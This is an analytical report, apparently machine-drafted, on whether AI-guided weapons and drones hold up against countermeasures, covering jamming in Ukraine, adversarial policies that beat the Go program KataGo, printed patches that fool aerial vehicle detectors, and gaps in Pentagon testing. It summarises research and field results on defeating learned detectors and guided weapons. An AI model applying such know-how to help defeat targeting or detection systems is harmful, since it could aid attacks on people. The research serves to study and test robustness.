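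In a simple, fair test, crews would fly the same model of drone under the same jamming, with terminal guidance switched on for a random half of the flights. If guidance raised the hit rate from 36% to 80%, a test with about 20 flights of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 of each. Add-on kits would make the test easier, because crews could fit them to half of a batch of otherwise identical drones. The software company Auterion planned to send Ukraine more than 33,000 kits with automatic targeting, according to Euromaidan Press, citing *Spiegel*.

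Onboard guidance very likely helps once a drone has locked on, because the drone no longer needs commands that a jammer could interrupt. But only 25% of catapult launches succeeded in the early tests, so even perfect guidance could not have produced a hit in more than a quarter of attempts.

### Ghost and Altius

In 2022 the American company Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance drones shaped like helicopters. Russian jamming disrupted them, according to DroneXL's account of a November 2025 Reuters investigation. Four sources said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and GPS jamming would affect the drone. Anduril's spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with Russian electronic warfare. Her defence is fair, because most drones at the time reportedly had hit rates as low as 10%.

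Anduril delivered an improved model, the Ghost X, in December 2023. In January 2025 a Ghost spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Germany. The company blamed a rotor fault, which it said it had fixed.

Anduril's Altius drone can carry a warhead and attack targets. The company sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, which summarises press coverage, says that Ukrainian forces gave up the company's drones because they crashed often and had other weaknesses. But Britain agreed in March 2025 to buy more Altius drones for Ukraine's navy, which the British defence ministry said was satisfied with them. A drone may suit one service but not another, particularly if one flies it over the Black Sea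 and the other over trenches where signals are jammed.

In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests at Eglin in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. Prior called such incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no success rate. The company also argued that failures are unavoidable in development.

In 2026 the Altius-600M hit every target in live-fire tests at sea in Taiwan, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions*. The summary does not give the number of drones tested. With three hits out of three, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would extend down to 44%.

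Jamming clearly contributed to the Ghost's failure in 2022, but there is no prewar test score to compare with its performance in the war. The Altius crashed on an American range, so at least some of its problems were unrelated to Russian countermeasures.

### Nets, decoys and interceptors

When jamming stops working, an opponent can try to hide the target, offer the drone a false one, or physically stop the drone. There are few documented examples of Russia doing this against AI-guided drones. One hint comes from the Russian soldiers who complained in March 2026 that HX-2s were hitting repair crews and "road network installation teams", in UNITED24 Media's translation. Russian uses the same word for "net" and "network", so these teams were probably hanging anti-drone nets over roads, where the nets can catch drones however well they steer.

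Smoke and camouflage work against the camera. Camouflage has to keep the software from finding the target in the first place, but smoke can also hide a target that the drone is already following. If the drone keeps flying toward the target's last detected position, it may still hit a parked vehicle, while a moving one has a better chance of escaping. Wrecks could make cheap decoys, since the HX-2's software cannot recognise that a target is already destroyed. A pilot with a clear picture can reject a wreck, so wrecks would work best alongside jamming.

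There are better figures for shooting drones down, though they come from Ukraine's defence against Russian drones. Ukraine's general staff said its forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones, or 91%, in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). These drones had long been among Russia's most effective weapons near the front. The count is Ukraine's own and may include drones stopped by jamming.

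Interception on this scale limits what better guidance can achieve. If 9% of drones get through and 40% of those hit, 3.6% of drones launched hit something. Doubling the hit rate to 80% would raise that to only 7.2%, and so would reducing the share shot down from 91% to 82%. Black thought the HX-2's speed and agility made it harder to shoot down, and those qualities may matter as much as its software if Russian defences improve in the same way.

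## How opponents defeat systems that learned from data

Software that recognises vehicles in drone images learns from labelled pictures. Developers usually test it on held-out data, which are pictures from the same collection that they didn't use in training. A high score on those pictures is a poor guide to how the software will do against someone searching for its mistakes. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained a program that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, in 97% of games.

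### Average error and worst-case error

Let e(x) be the chance that the software makes a mistake in situation x, and p(x) the share of the test that consists of that situation. Then

average error = the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all situations

worst-case error = the largest e(x) for any situation x in A

where A is the set of situations that an opponent can bring about. Suppose some software has to find vehicles that can look three different ways.

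| What the vehicle looks like | Share of test pictures | Share in a wooded region | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Partly under trees | 9.9% | 49% | 10% |
| Covered in cut branches | 0.1% | 1% | 80% |

The software misses 2.0% of vehicles in the test and 6.2% in the wooded region, although nobody there is trying to fool it. The increase comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. If an opponent covers every vehicle in branches, the software misses 80%.

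A bigger test of the same kind would only measure the 2.0% more precisely. A test with 2,000 pictures would include about two vehicles covered in branches on average, with a 14% chance of including none.

A missile tested mostly against targets that fly high and straight has the same weakness, but its engineers know that height and turning matter and can vary both in tests. Nobody can list every way a vehicle might look, and the pictures that defeat the software may be easy for a person to recognize.

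In games, the usual worst-case measure is exploitability, the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against a copy of itself, it breaks even on average. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the program's exploitability is 0.1 points per round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly for the games it tests. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, so nobody can calculate it exactly for Go. Researchers can only train an attacker and see how often it wins, which shows the program is at least that exploitable.

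### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it plays out the promising moves in a search before choosing one.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by a similar method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its reply, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It started from random play against an early version of KataGo, and the researchers moved it on to stronger versions as it began to win.

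The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched version of the Go program KataGo, found a much more serious flaw. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

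This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attack still won 1,007 of 1,052 games (96%), and 97% of games against the unpatched version. Even with ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

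The program that attacks KataGo plays Go poorly. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that such programs are "still pretty weak" and that the team had beaten them fairly easily. The attacker's wins therefore come from a specific flaw in KataGo.

People can exploit the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost unbeatable. Others have since used the attack against several leading programs. Because Pelrine is an expert, his win rate doesn't show how well an ordinary amateur would do.

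### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo began training on positions taken from the cyclic attack, at first in 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

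In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The defences were KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and a different kind of neural network called a vision transformer.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
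|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | new cyclic | 512 | 81% |
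| After nine rounds | same new cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues. The new "gift" attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped it from capturing back. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variants of the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably protect it against the rest.

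The defences did help. After nine rounds, one new attacker won 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, whereas KataGo without any defence had lost 97% at that setting. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. However, the defender could learn to stop an attack only after encountering it.

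The vision transformer result shows that the flaw does not come only from KataGo's type of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixed design did better, lowering the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But that test used 24 existing attack games, so it doesn't show how well the design would resist an attacker trained against it.

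KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for ring-shaped ones. The network seems to need examples of nearly every variation to learn this exception, which people usually understand after a few.

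More recent results from other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against a program that plays a small version of Liar's Poker, and the more the program had practised against itself, the less success they had in exploiting it. But an attacker's low score may also mean that the attacker was not very good. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that programs trained with two-player methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained attacker still learned to win more than half its games against every one of them.

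In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but other people had already beaten it with the cyclic attack. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early and then protected his lead. This was sound play with a head start, so the match provides little evidence about whether KataGo still has its hidden flaws.

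### What the Go attackers had that an enemy lacks

The attackers could play as many games as they liked against an opponent that never changed. A loss used up only computing time, whereas a soldier who tries out an idea against an attack drone may not survive to try another. If 0.1% of the things an opponent could try would defeat a system, 3,000 random tries have a 95% chance of including at least one success, by the same formula as for a salvo of missiles. Training is much more efficient than random tries because the attacker learns from its near misses.

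The Go attackers also learned after every game whether their attack had worked. If a drone misses a truck, the truck's crew may not know whether camouflage, a jammer, low cloud or a broken motor caused the miss. Go players can also place a stone exactly where they want it, but a pattern painted on a truck gets dirty and looks different from every angle.

The cyclic attacker depended heavily on access to KataGo's network. When Wang and colleagues ran it, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, so a person who understands why an attack works can adapt it to a program the attacker never trained against.

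A state would have enough computing power to copy the method. Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or roughly three weeks on 100.

In one respect, the danger is greater in war than in Go. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, so the defender has relatively few kinds of surprise to prepare for. An army can change how its vehicles look, where they park and how they move, and these changes can be worthwhile even if they succeed less than 97% of the time.

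### Printed patterns seen from the air

Researchers can also design a printed pattern that makes a particular model less likely to detect an object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on real cars and said that physical attacks on aerial detectors had been studied relatively little. They had full access to the detector, a widely used older model called YOLOv3, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what an enemy could expect.

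The researchers first added the patterns to images digitally, either on the car's roof or on the ground around it. They then printed the patterns and filmed three cars with them, from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The table shows how much the patterns reduced the detector's confidence score for the presence of an object.

| Pattern | Setting | Reduction in confidence |
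|---|---|---|
| On the roof | computer images | 73% |
| Around the car | computer images | 86% |
| On the roof | filmed from 40 m | 66–80% |
| Around the car | filmed from 40 m | 57% and 25% |
| On the roof | filmed from 60 m | 79% in shade, 49% and 25% in sun |

The pattern around the car worked best in the computer tests but much less well outdoors. The roof pattern kept nearly all its effect at 40 metres but lost a third to two-thirds of it in sunlight at 60 metres. This comparison is rough because the researchers calculated the reduction differently for the two settings. The paper's summary gives only the better results, from 40 metres. The video has more than 7,000 frames but only three cars, so the sample is smaller than the frame count suggests.

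Lowering a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a car would normally score 0.9, an 80% reduction brings the score down to 0.18 and the detector misses the car. A 25% reduction leaves the score at about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car.

On the computer images, the designed roof pattern cut the detector's overall accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%. Covering part of the roof, even without a special design, therefore produced about 70% of the drop. Woo and Lee credit the designed patterns with most of the damage, which fits their confidence figures better, since the random pattern reduced the detector's confidence by only 29%.

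An enemy would also have to cope with an unfamiliar camera. Woo and Lee cite earlier research showing that differences between cameras strongly affect whether such patterns work. An attack drone is also harder to fool because its view of the target keeps changing until impact.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

A well-known story suggests that people can fool a detector without any access to it. In *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a system built by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect people. Eight US Marines tried to approach the system unseen, and it detected none of them. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree.

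Marines took a day to work out how to trick an AI security camera, according to *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023). Scharre's explanation, quoted by Business Insider, is that "the AI had been trained to detect humans walking".

Scharre heard this anecdote from a man he calls "Phil". A comment printed in Business Insider connects it to Squad X, a programme to give small infantry units better sensors and other equipment. DARPA (2018) names Lieutenant Colonel Phil Root as the programme's manager. Root would have been well placed to know what happened, but it is only a guess that he was the source. The press accounts give no date for the test and no figures for how often the system detected people who walked normally. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the tricks defeated a good detector or a poor one.

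The explanation is still plausible, because a network trained only on walking people may not recognize a somersaulting one. Unlike soldiers in battle, the Marines also faced no risk of being shot if a trick failed. A cardboard box moving slowly across a road might escape detection by the software but still attract a sentry's attention.

### What an opponent can do at first contact

Learned systems can fail for three quite different reasons, and an opponent needs different things to exploit each.

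| Cause of failure | Example | What the opponent needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions that nobody intended | bad weather, a new region | nothing | from first contact |
| Deception with little knowledge | the Marines' box and branches | a good guess about what the software recognises | from first contact, with uncertain results |
| An attack optimised against the model | the cyclic attack, designed patterns | the model or a close copy, and many trials | usually after capturing equipment |

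Unfamiliar conditions alone can make a detector much less accurate. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and other changes to their images, the detector's accuracy score fell from 56% to 34%, even with no pattern on the cars. An opponent can exploit this by moving in bad weather, like the cloud near Pokrovsk that once made an HX-2 crew give up.

An opponent who knows little about the system can also use deception from the first day. Armies already have nets, paint and dummy vehicles, and chaff and flares fooled earlier sensors in a similar way. The Marines may have succeeded on their first attempts, but an army in the field would probably have to learn which tricks work by trying many and comparing notes on which vehicles survived.

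An optimised attack normally requires a copy of the software. Opponents might recover one from a crashed drone, if its memory survives and the designers have not encrypted it. Their engineers could then test attacks on a computer without risking anyone. This would give them most of the advantages the Go researchers had, although they would still have to make the attack work outdoors.

An opponent could also prepare before the war by attacking a public model and hoping that the enemy's is similar. Wang and colleagues warn that an attack developed on an open-source system could be used against a closed one. Their results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that the attack would work much less often on the second system, unless people can understand it and adapt it as Pelrine did.

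Software updates may force the opponent to start again. An attack trained against an early version of KataGo, for example, did not work well against later ones. But an update made for other reasons might leave the flaw in place, and designers have no general theory for working out which flaws remain. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still do not agree on why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. They propose that the cause is interference between features, which occurs because networks store more features than they have room to keep separate. Most of their evidence comes from very small networks, and only one of their four lines of evidence involves a standard image classifier.

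## Which of these failures testing could have caught

Engineers cannot test a weapon against a trick that nobody has thought of. Several weapons, however, failed against tricks that their own side already knew about. Others failed against equipment that only good intelligence could have revealed, or that the enemy developed after seeing the weapon in use. For each case, the countermeasure was

- omitted, if the weapon's owners knew of the threat before the war but left it out of their tests;
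- misrepresented, if they tested against a weaker or different stand-in;
- unknown, if it existed before the war but they had not learned of it;
- a response, if the opponent developed or adopted it because of the weapon's use.

Some cases fit two of these descriptions. The table leaves out weapons such as the Mark 14 torpedo and the early HX-2 drone, whose own faults caused most of their failures.

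| Weapon | Countermeasure | Class | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | jamming | omitted, response | German bombing beams |
| German night-fighter radar | Window | omitted | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| Sparrow and early Sidewinder | low, turning MiGs and ambushes | misrepresented, response | Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam |
| AIM-9P Sidewinder | Soviet flares | misrepresented | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
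| Excalibur | GPS jamming | misrepresented, response | GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine |
| T5 torpedo | towed noise-maker | unknown | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| Patriot, 1991 | Scuds that broke up | unknown | Other guided missiles |
| Styx | jamming and chaff | unknown, response | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| Israeli ground-attack aircraft | SA-6 and dense defences | unknown, response | Israeli aircraft in 1973 |
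| SA-2 | evasion and jamming pods | response | Other guided missiles |
| JDAM in Ukraine | jamming of bomb and aircraft | response | GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine |
| Patriot, 2025 | manoeuvring missiles | response | How quickly opponents adapt |

Better tests could have revealed at least part of the problem in five of the 12 cases. In eight, the opponent was responding to the weapon's use, so even very good tests would have missed something. These counts are rough, because after a failure almost any countermeasure looks foreseeable.

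### Threats that the owners knew about

Germany had its own foil strips, Düppel, before the RAF dropped Window on Hamburg, so it knew that foil could blind radar. The Luftwaffe would have seen how badly its box system worked against foil if aircraft had dropped Düppel in front of working night-fighter crews, but secrecy seems to have prevented such a test.

Radio jamming was also familiar by 1940, and the officer who set up the X-Gerät beams said the Germans had expected it. The Knickebein trials that satisfied the Luftwaffe apparently tested only whether crews could follow an undisturbed beam. But the British built their jammers after discovering the beams, so Knickebein failed partly because the British responded to it.

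American testers fired the Sparrow and Sidewinder at drones flying high and straight, which were a poor stand-in for MiGs. The Mitchell Institute's *Innovate to Survive* describes American air forces entering the Vietnam War optimised for striking the Soviet Union and defending the homeland. The MiG-17 was already known. *Freedom's Flying Snake* describes how Nationalist Chinese pilots met MiG-17s in September 1958, when the Sidewinder had its first success in combat. Those MiGs could fly higher and faster than the Nationalists' F-86s, and a MiG-17 flying high is a much easier target than one circling near the ground. The later MiG-21 ambushes were a response to American operations, so no test in the 1950s could have included them.

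The AIM-9P is the clearest example of testing against a poor substitute for the enemy's countermeasures, if Manclark remembered correctly. In a passage quoted in *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012), he explains that the missile was designed to reject American flares, but Soviet flares had a different burn time, intensity and separation. His squadron discovered the problem after the CIA gave it a flare dispenser from a Soviet attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan. Mechanics had the dispenser working on a MiG-21 in four hours.

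The 2014 test of the Excalibur shell included GPS jamming, but perhaps much less than the shell faced in Ukraine. If so, the test understated the threat. Russia's jamming also became far more effective after Ukraine had used the shell for about a year, so part of the shell's decline in effectiveness came from Russia adapting to it.

More realistic tests would help in all these cases. They need not be large, but they must include the right countermeasure, and getting it onto the range is the hard part. If a countermeasure cuts a weapon's hit rate from 90% to 10%, five shots are nearly enough to detect the drop. A weapon that still hits 90% of the time will hit at least four times out of five in 92% of such tests, while one that hits 10% of the time will do so in about one test in 2,000.

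### Threats that called for better intelligence

The Allies had a noise-maker ready almost as soon as the T5 entered service. The Germans apparently did not know about it, though they might have guessed, since the same device already set off acoustic mines.

Patriot's makers had a harder problem in 1991. Iraq probably had not planned for its modified Scuds to break up, so even a spy in its missile programme might have learned nothing useful. Tracking the missiles in flight or examining wreckage would have been more informative.

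Israel developed its jammers and chaff in response to the Styx missile after it sank the *Eilat*, and the Egyptian and Syrian crews do not seem to have known about them until 1973. Chaff was 30 years old by then, but no test with ordinary chaff would have shown how well Israel's combination of jammers and chaff worked.

Israel had no working jammer for the SA-6, which suggests it knew too little about the missile before the war to build one. Egypt and Syria had also strengthened their defences after their losses in 1967, partly in response to Israeli air power.

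Captured equipment can let testers study a threat they previously knew little about. For example, the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD, 1974) used Soviet Atoll missiles in flare tests. The division also compared missile performance against a C-130 transport flying low-level missions. But intelligence is useful to testers only if they receive it in time.

### Countermeasures developed in response

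The Americans improvised their jamming pods and Wild Weasels after the SA-2 began shooting down aircraft, so a Soviet spy could not have reported them in 1964. Soviet testers could have partly anticipated evasive dives, though, by trying the missile against a fighter that turned hard at the last moment.

GPS jamming was well known when Ukraine received the JDAM, but Russia adjusted its jamming after the bomb arrived. If Ukrainian and American intelligence is right that Russia modified the missiles that evaded Patriot in 2025, those changes were also a response to the system. Testing Patriot earlier against a manoeuvring missile might have shown a general weakness, but not how Russia would exploit it.

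When an enemy finds a new countermeasure, forces need to fix the weapon quickly or switch to another. Ukrainian gunners could give up Excalibur because they had other shells. Free-play tests, in which people acting as the enemy can change tactics after each trial, might reveal some countermeasures early. But the players can use only the equipment on the range, and they have days rather than months to adapt.

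Fixing a weapon quickly can also conflict with testing it thoroughly. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon's software testing has not kept pace with how quickly developers now change the software. A team that updates a drone every week may defeat the latest jammer, but most versions of the drone will never go through an operational test.

### Why testers leave countermeasures out

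Secrecy is one reason tests may lack realistic countermeasures. Forces hide their own methods so that enemies cannot copy or counter them, as Britain did with Window. They also hide what they know about enemy equipment, since a realistic copy of a jammer on a range would show how much they had learned. The National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021) examined American test ranges at DOT&E's request, including whether they could imitate the threats and countermeasures of an opponent nearly as strong as the United States. The full answer is classified, and the National Academies published only an unclassified version.

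Jamming at home also disrupts people who have nothing to do with the test. A 10-kilowatt jammer like Russia's Zhitel has a clear line of sight to an airliner flying at 10,000 metres about 400 km away. If it pointed its full power at the airliner, its signal there would still be some 70,000 times as strong as the GPS signal.

A weak jammer nearby can imitate a strong one far away, but only briefly. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a one-watt jammer 300 metres away is as strong at the receiver as a 10-kilowatt jammer 30 kilometres away. A shell flying at 300 metres per second would stay within 300 metres of the weak jammer for about two seconds, but it would spend 100 seconds within 30 kilometres of a real Zhitel jammer beside the target. Testers could lengthen the exposure by placing many weak jammers along the route, but this would cost more.

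The trade newspaper Defense News reports that American organisers need approval for tests that interfere with GPS or communications, and that the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission each have their own rules. Outside military bases, organisers also need permission to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. That is a reasonable safety rule, particularly when someone is trying to disrupt the drone's navigation.

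Many ranges lack the equipment for jamming tests. The most advanced, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are so busy testing complex systems that small companies have trouble getting in. John Sawyer, a Pentagon drone analyst, said such tests were "tough" for anyone with little money and a tight schedule.

Programme managers may also have a reason to avoid rigorous tests, because a bad result can delay or end a programme. Direct evidence of this motive is scarce, but *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said the 2025 cuts to DOT&E were made partly because the office planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. The official explanation for the cuts was efficiency.

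### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on autonomous weapons requires testers to consider an enemy who adapts. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 Directive 3000.09, testing, training and tactics would "ensure" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons worked as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), adds that these adversaries will be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But it requires only "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work, which Scharre (2023) calls "a softer requirement".

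The softer wording is more accurate, since no test can ensure success against an enemy who adapts. Mentioning countermeasures makes it harder to justify omitting a known jammer, although a programme could still argue that including it was not "practicable". "Adaptive" is the most demanding word because, taken strictly, it rules out relying on a fixed set of jammers that the organisers choose in advance.

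The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so it did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days. The memorandum also requires a yearly review to keep up with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

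### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, does much of the checking that tests are realistic. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end contractor support within a week. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

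It later recovered some civilian posts. The figures are from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the totals are sums of its rows.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
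| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. In January 2026 it had about 4.6 programmes for each civilian post outside the front office, up from 3.7 before the cuts. With the longer list, it would have had seven per post.

Staff told GAO that, even with the shorter list, they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

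Weapons on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route get even less scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Two years earlier it had received $10.6 million specifically to expand that work. Staff worried that the armed services might use the faster route to avoid some tests.

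Supporters of the cuts thought the office had grown beyond its purpose. The senator who opened a July hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) said it had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle". Slow testing is a problem when an enemy adapts within weeks, and DOT&E did not foresee what would happen to Excalibur even when it was larger. But an official with too many programmes, or little knowledge of jamming, is less likely to notice that a test plan lacks the right jammer. It is too early to know whether the cuts have caused any failures in combat.

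It is also now harder for outsiders to check. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that republished the reports. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on its website in mid-August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation from Hegseth. The security argument has some merit, because the reports list threats that American ranges cannot imitate. But they also let the public see that testers had fired Excalibur under jamming, and how little the office had published about the jammers.

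### Drone trials under jamming in Alaska

In summer 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, began looking for a place to test attack drones under heavy jamming. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, preferred Ukraine and said there was "no better place in the world to test". But the US military was wary of formal involvement there, and approval became less likely as relations between the two governments worsened. Other countries had restrictions similar to those in the United States. DIU settled on a remote Army range near Fairbanks, Alaska.

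Testing in Ukraine would have given Russian forces a chance to study the drones and their signals, much as the British learned from German test beams in 1940.

The jammers in Alaska were a poor substitute for Russian ones. Soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division operated them, and much of the equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan. Unlike modern jammers, it could not change frequencies quickly under software control. On the first day, the jamming had less effect than DIU wanted. It was more effective by the end of the second day, partly because the soldiers switched from jamming the drones' control links to jamming satellite navigation.

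Neither of the two attack drones performed well under jamming, according to Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025). On the second day, a drone from the American company AV repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. One from the company Dragoon flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Both improved over the four days, but Defense News reported no hit rates.

A drone that fails against old jammers will probably fail against modern ones, but success against old jammers is much weaker evidence of how it would perform against modern ones. It is hard to tell whether jamming caused the failures, because most of the companies at the event had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, and Emeneker said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from software bugs. Flying each drone over the same route with the jammers on and off would help separate the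 two.

Two Ukrainian companies in the same DIU project tested their drones in Ukraine. By July 2025 one had met the requirements of its contract, but a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory. DIU had still not found a part of the armed forces willing to buy any of the project's drones.

The 11th Airborne Division and DIU held another event near Fort Greely later that year. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) describes jamming specialists from across the division working with makers of drones and counter-drone systems. The HX-2 did far better under jamming in Lithuania in spring 2026 than either attack drone had in the June trials. Without comparable measurements of the jamming, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the drones.

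## Whether the record carries over to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The HX-2 drone comes close, but its pilot confirms the target. Hardly any combat hit rates for fully autonomous weapons are public, so forecasts have to rely on older weapons and on how autonomous ones differ from them.

### Flaws that every copy shares

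Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every weapon with the same software, so a whole fleet could fail at once. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, which limits the damage from any one mistake.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and each has a 10% chance of failing. The table compares three ways this could happen. In the last column, half the drones run one version of the software and half run another, and each version has its own flaw with a 10% chance of appearing.

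| | Independent failures | One flaw shared by all | Two software versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | 0.08% | 10% | 19% |
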